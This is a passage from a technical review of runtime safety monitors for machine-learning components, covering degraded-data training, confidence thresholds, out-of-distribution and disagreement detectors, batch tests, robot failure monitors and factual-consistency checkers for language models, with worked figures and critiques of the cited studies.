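Part of the availability cost is also debatable. The detector was right on more than three quarters of the images that the design-domain monitor rejected. The measure counts each of these correctly handled images as a loss, even though such a monitor is meant to reject them.

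The researchers then corrupted the test images with extra brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. Under the strongest noise, the detector erred on 81.6% of the images, and the input monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. Its safety gain (0.816) and availability cost (0.184) therefore add up to exactly 1, and switching the detector off would have given the same scores.

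The input monitor is more wasteful in fog. The heaviest fog raised the detector's error rate only to 29.3%, yet the monitor rejected 94.7% of the foggy images, and the detector was right on 70% of the images it rejected. With medium frosted-glass blur, the same monitor rejected 22% of the correct outputs and only 16% of the wrong ones, which is worse than rejecting outputs at random.

Dario and colleagues used the corruptions only to test these monitors, not to train them, so their results don't show how well the method of Vardal and colleagues works. They do suggest what that method could add, since a monitor trained on the detector's results in fog might learn that the detector still works fairly well there. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corruptions that are rare in practice, but they still conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often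 for safety-critical use.

### A monitor that caught no hazards

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained a monitor on an object detector's failures in real street photographs, with no artificial degradation. The monitor sorts driving conditions (including weather, road type, time of day, brightness and contrast) into ten groups with fuzzy boundaries and attaches a readable rule to each. One rule classifies the detector as unreliable in very dark pictures of city streets on clear nights.

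Most missed objects are harmless, so Salvi and colleagues also ran a test in which a miss counted only if the missed car was in a set region ahead of the vehicle. These hazardous misses occurred in about 0.5% of the images, or roughly a dozen times. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them, and its availability cost was 0.032. A neural network trained on the same data caught about 85%, but it wrongly rejected 77% of all images.

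Salvi and colleagues prefer the fuzzy monitor because it leaves the detector available. They attribute its lack of safety gain to having already excluded the two groups of conditions in which the detector was unreliable, which left little to gain. They may well be right, but on these figures a monitor that was switched off would have done slightly better, with the same safety gain and no loss of availability. The readable rules seem more useful for writing down the operational design domain, the project's other purpose.

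The monitors in their benchmark were also probably not all tested on the same images, so small differences between them mean little. If the images had been the same, safety gain and residual hazard would add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but for missed objects of any kind, the sums range from 0.40 to 0.47.

### From single frames to whole drives

The simple formulas treat every frame as a separate event and every error as equally dangerous. Guerin and colleagues therefore give a more general version, in which engineers score what happens to the vehicle. S is a safety score and M a score for progress with the journey, both averaged over the situations in the test:

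SG = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

RH = S(with a perfect component) − S(with monitor)

AC = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

Both versions were tested on a simulated car. In 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while faults such as smoke, sun flare or noise spoiled the camera image. The monitor looked for low contrast and for boxes that appeared suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car at once.

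| What they scored | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured frame by frame, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors and rejected only 8.6% of the frames that the detector got right. Over whole drives, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced availability by 80%. Availability fell so far because one alarm ended the run, so a false alarm on the fifth frame meant losing every frame after it. If false alarms were independent, the car would have about a 7% chance of getting through 30 good frames without stopping. A real car could set off again, so the 80% overstates the loss, but a frame-level score of 0.065 doesn't reveal the problem.

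Sometimes a false alarm is dangerous. Guerin and colleagues also tested a drone that has lost its position and must pick a landing zone from an aerial image. When they scored each candidate zone separately, the safety gain was 0.805 and the residual hazard was 0.195. When they scored only the zone the drone finally chose, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212. A monitor that rejects a safe zone may leave the drone with no other, and the drone then stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. Hawkins (2025) warns in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* that a car stopping for a sign that isn't there raises the risk of a rear-end collision. An unnecessary stop triggered by a monitor would carry the same risk.

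**Waiting for several risky frames.** Vardal and colleagues suggest that a monitor could wait to warn until it has seen more than one high-risk input. The table shows the results for the earlier hypothetical monitor over a group of three frames that are either all safe or all hazardous, assuming for now that its mistakes on successive frames are independent.

| Rule for a warning | Hazardous groups caught | False warnings on safe groups |
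|---|---|---|
| One risky frame (single frame) | 92% | 8% |
| Two risky frames out of three | 98% | 1.8% |
| Three in a row | 78% | 0.05% |

Requiring alarms on two out of three frames improves both columns of the table. If 1% of the groups were hazardous, though, the rule would still give 180 false warnings for every 98 true ones. On a real road, it would remove fewer false warnings than the table suggests, because mistakes on successive frames tend to occur together.

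Waiting also delays the response. At ten frames a second, the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 100 km/h covers 5.6 metres in that time. Whether this matters depends on how much time there is to spare. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) requires a monitor to predict a violation early enough for the system or its user to act. In Salvi and colleagues' example, the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, those fourteen frames last 1.4 seconds. A rule of three in a row uses up three of them before the car begins to respond.

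### What a sound test needs

The test images should differ from the monitor's training images in the same ways that images on the road will. For photographs, this means splitting the data by source image, which the road-sign experiment did not do. Footage should be split into larger units. Dario and colleagues split their development data by runway, because pictures of one runway are so alike that a random split would leak information between the subsets. For a car, the equivalent unit would be a stretch of road or a whole drive.

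Evaluators should also keep whole families of degradation, such as all kinds of blur, out of training, and report results for each type separately. An average over all five corruptions would have hidden the input monitor's failure on frosted-glass blur.

Some of the test data has to show real degradation and have labels from people. Such data will always be scarce, and a small sample supports only a modest claim. If a monitor catches all of 29 independent hazardous events, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of such events. If it catches all of 13, about as many as Salvi and colleagues had, the limit is 21%. Successive frames of one event count as one event here.

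It also helps to fix the alarm threshold before anyone looks at the test results, and to report two baselines alongside them: a monitor that never warns, and one that rejects the same share of inputs at random. Both take a minute to calculate, and either would have changed how readers interpret the runway and street results.

Last, the engineers should replay complete sequences with the component, the monitor and the vehicle's response all running. The useful figures are the share of hazardous events for which a warning came in time and the number of false warnings per hour. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame produces 36 false warnings an hour at ten frames a second, or fewer if the flagged frames come in clusters.

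### What practitioners report and what the guidance asks

Heyn and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners who build these systems, and five found it hard to define metrics, goals or limits for runtime checks. One wanted to know which score would ensure that a classification was correct. Another complaint was that computing power is scarce in a car, so a monitor has to use very little of it or run on a separate device. Suppliers may also keep a model's internals secret, which rules out any monitor that relies on internal features. One interviewee had noticed that passing detections through a "second opinion" lowers the true-positive rate, which is a loss of availability.

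The interviewees got little help from safety standards. ISO 26262, the established standard for electronics in road vehicles, sets acceptable hourly rates for hardware faults but not for software faults. Companies therefore often base the safety case on a monitor that uses no machine learning. One interviewee objected that this only shifts responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when the two together should make the system safe.

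Those interviews predate ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), which covers safety-related AI in production road vehicles. Hawkins, one of the researchers behind the road-sign method, has worked through the specification's requirements for a stop-sign detector. Developers must report any part of the input space where the component doesn't meet its safety requirements, specify what will keep it safe in operation, and give every test a pass or fail criterion. In the example, a pre-processing step can reject images that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera, and the vehicle can then go into a safe state.

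Hawkins's example also shows how to derive a target figure. The safety analysis starts with how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the analysis then accounts for how many of those frames the vehicle needs, along with its stopping distance. The resulting requirement is that the detector must find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Engineers could derive a monitor's target catch rate and false-alarm rate in the same way, instead of picking round numbers.

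This scheme allows synthetic data, with conditions. The developers in the example have too few photographs of heavy rain, so they make artificial ones with generative AI. They also use generative AI for glare and simple formulas for fog, and they check a random sample of the generated pictures. For verification, people who took no part in development assemble a separate dataset with extra images of extreme conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, using artificial images where they can't get real ones. A learned monitor is also an AI component, so it should meet the same requirements.

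Aviation guidance is still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in March 2024 for AI that assists or cooperates with people, and proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. EASA (2026) opened a further draft for comment until August. It extends to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent, so nobody in the cockpit could make up for a missed warning.

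In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions that a regulator might ask an applicant. Those relevant to degraded data include how the applicant selected and labelled the datasets, whether they are representative, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones, and how the operator will detect degraded performance and drifting data after deployment. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that, under EASA's guidance, the operational design domain must also serve as the framework for selecting, collecting and preparing data. An applicant who trains a monitor on artificial fog would therefore have to show that the fog severities come from the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. In its conference paper, EASA does not specify how many errors a monitor must catch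 or how many correct outputs it may reject. It asks that the amount of evidence match the safety risk and how far the operation relies on the system.

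## Monitors built without manufactured failures

Developers can also build a safety monitor without degrading any data. They then need another source of information about when the component fails, and each source requires its own assumption.

| Monitor | What developers need | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on degraded data | Labelled data and a list of likely degradations | Artificial failures resemble real ones |
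| Confidence threshold | The component's scores and a labelled sample | The component is less confident when it is wrong |
| Out-of-distribution detector | The component's training data | The component fails on unfamiliar inputs |
| Disagreement between models | A second model and a batch of new inputs | Models disagree where the component is wrong |
| Statistical test on a batch | A reference sample and a batch of new inputs | A measurable change goes with a loss of accuracy |
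| Trained on real failures | Records of past failures | Future failures resemble past ones |
| Fresh labels | People, or outcomes that arrive later | The labelled sample represents current inputs |

No published study appears to compare a monitor trained on degraded data with all six alternatives on the same component. Existing comparisons cover a few methods at a time, and most leave out manufactured failures.

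### Confidence thresholds

The simplest monitor rejects any output whose confidence is below a fixed threshold. It works with any classifier that provides confidence scores, and developers can choose the threshold using a labelled sample of ordinary data. It misses errors that the classifier makes with high confidence, which are common when the data is heavily corrupted.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) shows that a model's average confidence can change very little while the model gets much worse. It trained a model on data from one period and tested it, unchanged, on later periods. The signal was 1 minus the model's average confidence over all inputs, which would equal the error rate if the model were perfectly calibrated.

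| Data | Period | Error rate implied by confidence | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | January | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| Telegram | March | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Telegram | May | 24.2% | 34.6% |
| Reddit | 2019 | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| Reddit | 2023 | 26.8% | 34.5% |

An alarm set at 25% would never have gone off on the Telegram data, although the true error rate more than doubled. The signal still contains some information, since on Reddit it rose or stayed level every year, as the error rate did. But developers don't know how many points of extra error go with each point of lost confidence. They can estimate this from degraded datasets, because they know the true error rate on each one.

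### Unfamiliar inputs as a stand-in for errors

An out-of-distribution detector needs no examples of failure or list of degradations. Outside-the-Box, a simple detector of this kind, records the smallest and largest values that each of the component's internal features takes across the training images of a class. It then rejects any new image that has a feature value outside that feature's range.

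Guérin and colleagues object to judging such detectors by how well they separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, though not to the detectors themselves. The first of their three reasons is that nobody can say where the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar lies. With data as complex as images, even an ordinary test picture lies outside the range that the training examples span, so only the training examples themselves are clearly familiar. Human judgment doesn't settle the question, because a picture that looks odd to a person may be easy for a network.

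Second, as described at the start, a component can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. Third, developers don't need the stand-in to compare monitors, because they can run the component on their labelled test data and count how many of its errors each monitor catches.

Guérin and colleagues tested whether monitors rank differently when judged on catching a component's errors than when judged on detecting unfamiliar images. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new kinds of object, three with blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three with adversarial attacks. With two networks, this made 54 tests. They ran six monitors on every test and compared them in pairs, and the ranking changed with the measure. For example, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of the component's errors but did not stand out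 at detecting unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor from published out-of-distribution scores could therefore pick the wrong one.

The component gets some training images wrong, and these images tend to be outliers that stretch the box. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of rejections that were justified.

Their best-known result is that even a perfect detector of new kinds of object typically misses more than 7% of errors. If anything, this figure understates the share missed, because it depends on how many unfamiliar inputs the test contains. Suppose a classifier gets 6% of familiar images wrong. In a test with 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 of unknown objects, the classifier makes 1,060 errors, and a perfect detector catches 1,000 of them, or 94%. With only 10 images of unknown objects, the classifier makes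 70 errors, and the detector catches 10, or 14%.

Some of the other monitors' scores were also inflated. Most of the six need a threshold, and Guérin and colleagues used the best possible one for each test, which requires knowing where the errors are. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) examines how to choose the threshold. It also judges monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions, regardless of how familiar the input is.

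An advantage of out-of-distribution detection is that it can react to causes of failure missing from the degraded data, such as a patch of glare that pushes an image's features outside the box.

### Models that disagree

If two models were trained on the same data and give different answers to the same input, at least one of them is wrong. Checking for disagreement causes fewer false alarms than tests that look only at the inputs because, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out, the models still agree when a change doesn't affect the decision. But models trained on the same biased data make the same mistakes, which this check misses. Running several models also takes a lot of compute, and retraining the extra ones can take weeks or months.

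Chance disagreement between two models is a weak signal. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) introduces Detectron, a detector that trains models to disagree on purpose. Suppose a hospital has a diagnostic classifier and records from 20 new patients, without diagnoses. Detectron trains a second classifier to give the right answers on the old training data while contradicting the first classifier on the new patients. If the new patients resemble the old ones, the second classifier can hardly do this without getting old cases wrong. If they don't, the old data puts few limits on its answers for them, so it can contradict the first classifier freely.

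The first aim has to come first. Detectron therefore gives each new patient a weight of

λ = 1 / (number of new patients + 1)

With 20 patients, contradicting the first classifier on all of them counts for 20/21 as much as one correct answer on the old data. Detectron trains up to five such classifiers in turn, each on the patients for whom the earlier ones still agreed with the first classifier. It then repeats the process on 100 batches of ordinary patients, and raises an alarm if there is more disagreement on the new batch than on 95% of the ordinary batches.

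*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a successor to Detectron. Detectron has to train new models for every batch and keep the training data, which is awkward if the data are medical records. D3M avoids both by building uncertainty into the component's last layer, so that the layer describes a range of plausible answers. For each batch, it draws many sets of answers from that range, finds the set that differs most from the component's usual answers, and compares that difference with those recorded on ordinary batches.

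The table gives the percentage of shifted batches that each method detected, for batches of 10 and 50 inputs. The heart records and tissue images came from hospitals not in the training data. The photographs came from a second attempt to collect a standard dataset, so the change is subtle. The component was less accurate on all three.

| Method | Heart records, 10 / 50 | Tissue images, 10 / 50 | Photographs, 10 / 50 |
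|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the component's outputs | 13 / 46 | 16 / 87 | 7 / 12 |
| Classifier that tells old inputs from new | 15 / 98 | 11 / 59 | 3 / 4 |
| Ordinary group of models, by uncertainty | 13 / 64 | 14 / 82 | 33 / 68 |
| Detectron, by disagreement | 24 / 82 | 97 / 96 | 37 / 83 |
| Detectron, by uncertainty | 45 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 35 / 92 |
| D3M | 38 / 69 | 89 / 99 | 40 / 74 |

Detectron's advantage is largest with small batches. With only 10 tissue images, it detected the change 97% of the time, while no other method in the original comparison exceeded 42%. On the heart records, most of the simpler methods needed about 100 patients to catch up.

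The comparison slightly favors D3M. Nguyen and colleagues allowed D3M a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, but their figures for the older methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a rate of 5%. They also left out the stronger version of Detectron, which measures uncertainty. D3M's results also varied a lot between runs. With 20 heart patients, it detected the change 25% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Its advantages are that it takes little compute and needs no stored patient data.

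Since every batch in the table came from a harmful shift, the table doesn't measure false alarms on harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested for false alarms with a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. They trained it on data from before 2018 and ran it on data from each later half-year. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, while the comparison methods did so more often. When they trained the model on adults up to age 52 and ran it on data that included older patients, performance fell and all the methods detected the change.

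Researchers are still studying how best to train models to disagree. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a replacement for Detectron's training objective. The replacement makes a difference only when there are more than two possible answers.

### Statistical tests on batches

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. Applied to a component's inputs, it can show that this month's patients differ from last year's, but not whether the difference matters. Testing the component's outputs is more relevant, but can still miss a loss of accuracy.

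*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step test that starts from the assumption that the component has become worse. The component counts as suitable only if the evidence against this assumption is strong enough.

1. For each input, the filter calculates 12 numbers from the component's scores, such as its confidence and the gap between its two highest scores.
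2. A logistic regression turns these numbers into an estimated probability that the answer is right: p(x) = σ(w·s(x) + b). Here s(x) is the list of numbers, w and b are weights fitted to ordinary labelled data, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
3. A statistical test compares the average of p(x) on the new batch with its average on a labelled test set. It tries to reject the hypothesis that the new average is lower by more than a margin m.

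Suppose the individual estimates average 0.90 on 1,000 test inputs and 0.88 on the new batch, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the margin is 0.05. With 100 new inputs, the filter's verdict is "inconclusive", because chance could explain the good result. With 400, it is "suitable". When there is too little data, an ordinary shift detector raises no alarm, whereas the filter does not approve the batch. The filter's default seems better for a safety decision.

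Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite photographs from different years and regions, with the margin set to zero. The component's accuracy had dropped by more than 3 percentage points in about 8,400 of them, and the filter never marked it as suitable in those cases. The filter made occasional mistakes when the drop was smaller. It marked the component as suitable at least 80% of the time when accuracy had risen by more than 3 points.

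These results depend on the probabilities staying honest on the new data, which no test can guarantee without labels. Pouget and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small sample from the new setting and correcting the margin:

m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_new

Each Δ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. Suppose the estimate is 88% on the test set, where the true accuracy is 90%, and 86% on the new data, where the labelled sample gives 80%. Without the correction, the component would pass, because the estimated drop of 2 points is within the 5-point margin. The corrected margin is 0.05 − 0.02 − 0.06 = −0.03, so the new estimate would have to be at least 3 points above the old one. The component therefore fails, as it should after a true drop of 10 points. Pouget and colleagues did not apply this correction in their main experiments.

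The filter judges average accuracy over a batch, and its developers say it does not address safety-critical uses where each output matters. They also report that no existing method was suitable for a direct comparison, so the good results show that the filter works on these datasets but not that it beats the alternatives.

### Robots that fail often enough to learn from

A road-sign classifier that is right 98% of the time makes 1,000 errors in 50,000 signs, and someone has to label all 50,000 to find them. Real failures are easier to collect from robots that handle objects. Their control software often fails in a third or half of its attempts, and anyone can see at the end whether a task such as stacking plates succeeded. Two methods from October 2026 differ in whether they use these failures.

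*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on both successful and failed runs. The only human input is the outcome of each run. Every moment of a successful run gets the label 0, and the label in a failed run rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. These labels are crude in the same way as a condition label. If a robot drops a plate a fifth of the way through a failed run, that moment is labelled only 0.2. One part of the monitor scores the current camera image. Another predicts what the scene will look like after the robot's next planned movements and scores that prediction. If either score is too high, the monitor raises an alarm before the robot moves.

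In four simulated settings, ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 0.80, and its first warning in a failed run came 41% of the way through on average, with missed failures counted as 100%. The main alternatives were monitors based on uncertainty about the next action, detectors of unfamiliar behaviour, and a supervised monitor called SAFE. ReAP ranked first in all four settings on a score that combines accuracy with early warning, but the value of the failure data varied. With one robot controller, ReAP scored 0.780, against 0.751 for the best detector of unfamiliar behaviour. With another, it scored 0.651, against 0.545. On real robots, it ranked first in two of three tasks.

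*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) builds its monitor from successful runs only. The monitor reads the robot controller's internal activations and estimates what share of the task remains. If successful runs take 200 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100. If the monitor estimates 80% instead, the robot is 30 percentage points behind, and the monitor raises an alarm once this lag passes a threshold. The estimate is a weighted sum of activations the controller already computes, so the monitor adds almost no delay.

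AUROC here is the chance that the monitor gives a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one. The Progress Probe reached 0.909 for whole runs, represented by their highest score, and 0.788 for single moments, called states. The rivals in the table also learned from 300 failed runs.

| Monitor | Failed runs in training | AUROC, whole runs | AUROC, single states | Failures caught at 5% false alarms |
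|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probe | None | 0.909 | 0.788 | 64% |
| SAFE, simple network | 300 | 0.930 | 0.894 | 77% |
| SAFE, network with memory | 300 | 0.923 | 0.851 | 72% |
| Robometer, a large vision-language model | 300 | 0.922 | 0.830 | 72% |

Failure data made little difference when ranking whole runs but helped much more when ranking single states, which matter more when a robot has to stop in time. On tasks absent from training, the Progress Probe matched SAFE's simple network for whole runs (AUROC 0.900 against 0.896) but not for single states (0.794 against 0.866). AUROC also doesn't measure how late the warnings come. With false alarms held at 5%, the Progress Probe had caught only 19% of the failures by halfway through the run.

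Part of the score may reflect elapsed time. The expected remainder keeps falling after the average finishing time and becomes negative, so at step 300 the lag is at least 0.5 even if the monitor estimates that no work remains. Elapsed time alone might therefore separate many failed runs from successful ones, as it did in the robot benchmarks mentioned earlier, but Bhardwaj and colleagues did not compare the monitor with a plain timer.

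Bhardwaj and colleagues' results on a real robot are harder to interpret. They report an average AUROC of 0.78 for single states, the highest of any method, but the plain mean of the six task scores they list is 0.72. By that measure, another monitor trained only on successes gets 0.76. On a task of pouring coffee beans, the Progress Probe scored 0.26, far worse than guessing, and they suggest that spilled beans are too small to affect the activations much. Yet it scored 0.84 on the same task when they left that task out of its training. Swings this large, with 20 test runs per task, are a reason not to read much into small differences.

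The two October papers do not compare their monitors with each other, and neither includes a monitor trained on artificially degraded runs.

### Fresh labels after deployment

Garg and colleagues proved that a label-free monitor needs an assumption about how the data have changed. Fresh labels replace that assumption with evidence, and the argument for collecting them is strongest in medicine. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study that followed seven acute kidney injury prediction models over nine years. The models remained good at ranking patients by risk, but their probabilities drifted away from the true rates. A doctor who treated everyone above a 10% risk would have treated the wrong number of patients. Detecting this drift requires comparing the predictions with what happened to the patients.

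*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should make such comparisons routinely. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Checks tend to be manual and occasional, so by the time clinicians notice a decline in performance, it may already have harmed patients. The paper proposes testing first whether the data have changed and then whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerable amount, which requires true labels. It also calls for separate results for different groups of patients, because a good average can hide a decline in one group.

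Labels cost money and arrive late, and 100 of them can estimate an accuracy of 90% only to within about 6 percentage points. Hospitals can sometimes use a substitute that arrives sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90 days, but Dolin and colleagues warn that substitutes add noise and may become less reliable. Labeling the cases the model is least certain about finds errors faster, but it overstates the model's error rate unless the analysis corrects for how the cases were selected.

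When developers replace one model with another, they can save most of the labels. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) starts from the fact that inputs on which both models agree cannot affect the difference in their accuracy:

accuracy(new) − accuracy(old) = (inputs only the new model gets right − inputs only the old model gets right) / n

Suppose the models disagree on 200 of 10,000 inputs. People label those 200 and find that only the new model is right on 120, only the old one on 50, and neither on 30. The new model is therefore more accurate by 70/10,000, or 0.7 percentage points, and nobody had to label the other 9,800 inputs. In realistic updates, the two models agree on 80% to 99.9% of inputs. However, the method measures only the difference in accuracy. If both models misread a foggy sign in the same way, nobody labels that input and the error goes unnoticed.

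### Choosing a monitor, and combining several

Training a monitor on manufactured failures suits components whose errors are harmful and hard to notice, provided engineers can identify and imitate the causes. A road-sign camera in fog is a good example. A monitor trained this way can check a single input immediately, which batch tests can't do.

If the component's confidence already separates right answers from wrong ones in realistic tests, a threshold on it is enough. Disagreement and batch tests suit hospitals and businesses, where a decision to withdraw or retrain a model can wait for 50 or 500 cases. Real failures are the best training material where they are frequent, easy to see and cause little damage. Only fresh labels, among these methods, can reveal that the correct answers have changed, so any system that can obtain some should use them.

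Most of these methods can be usefully combined with degraded data. Confidence and out-of-distribution monitors need thresholds, which developers can set using the errors that degraded data produce. The Suitability Filter learns what a correct answer looks like from ordinary data only. Developers could add degraded copies with known answers so that it also learns how the scores look when the component fails in fog, although Pouget and colleagues did not test this. An out-of-distribution detector can run alongside a trained monitor and take over when an input resembles nothing in the degraded data.

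People can then check the whole arrangement by labelling fresh outputs, including some that the monitor let through. Suppose the monitor flags 10% of outputs. Engineers label 200 flagged outputs and 200 others, both chosen at random, and find 60 errors in the first group and 4 in the second. The safety gain is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, the availability cost is 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07, and the residual hazard is 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018. Because the second group contains only four errors, the residual hazard could plausibly be anywhere between 0.005 and 0.045. The engineers could not have estimated it from flagged outputs alone. They can add some of the 64 real errors to the degraded images for the monitor's next round of training and keep the rest for testing.

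## Deliberate errors as training data for monitors of language models

Engineers can produce examples of a language model's failures by altering either the text it reads or the text it writes. Suppose a shop's assistant answers customers' questions from retrieved documents, and one document gives a kettle a two-year guarantee. Engineers can apply the image method to text by deleting half the words in the document, asking the assistant about the guarantee and checking whether it still answers "two years". Or they can change the correct answer to "five years" and label it as wrong, without running the assistant.

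Write f for the assistant, Ω(x) for the correct answer to question x, T for a corruption of the input and U for an edit that makes a correct answer y false. The two kinds of label are

corrupted input: label = 1 if f(T(x)) ≠ Ω(x), and 0 otherwise

edited output: label of U(y) = 1

The assistant appears only in the first line. "Five years" is certainly wrong, but nobody has shown that the assistant would write it. The assistant may copy numbers reliably but make a different error, such as giving the kettle the guarantee of a toaster on the same page.

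Suppose 10% of an assistant's real errors are wrong numbers and 90% are mix-ups between products. A monitor trained on altered numbers might catch 95% of the wrong numbers and 30% of the mix-ups. It would score 95% on a test set of altered numbers but catch only 36.5% of the assistant's real errors (0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 30%).

One advantage of deliberately edited outputs is that the inserted errors are still errors after developers replace the assistant, whereas a record of one assistant's failures may not describe the next one's.

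### Corrupting the input

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) is the closest text counterpart of the road-sign experiment. Garg and Beck gave five language models science questions, reading-comprehension passages and common-sense questions, and damaged the prompts by deleting words, replacing them with words such as "the", scrambling their letters, or adding irrelevant sentences. They damaged between 10% and 100% of the chosen part of each prompt. They protected the answer choices, and the words in a passage that contained the answer, so that the original answer would still be correct. At 100% deletion, though, a multiple-choice question has lost most of its content, and a right answer may be luck, as when the sign classifier labels a blank picture 50.

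Garg and Beck then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict failure. It used only the activations after the first block of the network, before the model had written any of its answer. Its AUROC averaged 0.78. Flagging the 10% of prompts it rated riskiest caught roughly a quarter of all failures, 2.6 times as many as flagging 10% at random. This could help decide which questions to check, but it would miss about three quarters of the failures. All the corruptions were artificial, although the paper is motivated partly by real transcription and scanning errors.

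Assistants that retrieve documents can also fail when the documents are wrong. *RAGStress* (2026) corrupts a knowledge base in different ways and to different degrees, and records how far a model's accuracy falls. It tests 700 questions under 15 conditions, 12 of them corrupted. These records resemble the condition labels of the road-sign experiment, and a monitor could learn from them.

Engineers have to check that the intended corruption happened. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found that its software often altered fewer passages than requested, which invalidated its comparison of different kinds of corruption. Engineers also have to decide what counts as a failure. If an assistant repeats a false claim from a corrupted document, its answer should count as a failure for a monitor that checks truth, but not for one that checks faithfulness to the document.

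### Checkers of summaries

Editing outputs to introduce errors became popular because people are slow and expensive at finding errors in text. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) wanted a model to detect whether a summary is consistent with its source news article. They tried to collect labels from online workers, who agreed with each other too little for the labels to be reliable.

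So they made the errors with rules. They took a sentence from an article and changed it in one of these ways:

- **Entity or number swap.** Software replaced a name or number with another from the same article.
- **Pronoun swap.** "His" became "her", for example.
- **Negation.** "Snow was predicted" became "Snow wasn't predicted".

FactCC, a checker made by fine-tuning the language model BERT, was trained on 1,003,355 examples, about half of them wrong. The correct examples were original sentences and paraphrases made by translating sentences into another language and back. The software also repeated or deleted occasional words so that FactCC would tolerate clumsy writing.

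The test was stricter than the one for the road-sign monitor, because it used real outputs. Kryściński and colleagues labelled 503 sentences that summarisation models had written. FactCC's balanced accuracy was 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same model trained on two large human-labelled collections for related tasks scored only about 52%. Training on artificial errors in news articles therefore worked better than training on human labels for related tasks. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved failures of common sense, which people notice easily but which are hard to turn into an editing rule.

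Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, asked whether such edits resemble the errors summarisers make. They used the same rules and a second method, which took the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model on the theory that lower-ranked outputs contain more natural errors. They trained three kinds of checker on the data from each method and tested them on real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which stay close to the original wording, and of BBC articles from the XSum collection, which are one sentence long and rephrase much more freely. The table shows the best checker's balanced accuracy in each case, in per cent.

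| Training data | New artificial errors | Real CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Real XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edits | Over 90 | 76.7 | 53.6 |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | Over 90 | 72.1 | 54.2 |
| 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries | – | 55.9 | 78.7 |

On XSum, the checkers trained on tens of thousands of artificial examples did little better than guessing. A developer who tested them only on artificial errors would have missed this. Accuracy on real CNN/Daily Mail summaries also fluctuated during training while accuracy on artificial ones stayed steady, so a developer couldn't use the artificial score to decide when to stop training.

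The types of error explain much of this. About 60% of the errors in the XSum summaries added information that was not in the article, while the rules mostly rearranged what was already in it. The CNN/Daily Mail summarisers more often garbled events when they shortened or merged sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The rules produced errors about events almost entirely by swapping pronouns.

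The training sentences labelled "correct" were probably a problem too, because the method treats human reference summaries as accurate. Goyal and Durrett cite a finding that about 75% of XSum's reference summaries contain claims the article doesn't support, so many of these sentences may have been wrong before anyone edited them.

The checker in the last row of the table was trained on real errors, taken from 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries. It was by far the best on XSum but nearly useless on CNN/Daily Mail. Training errors, whether real or artificial, have to match the errors that the monitored system makes.

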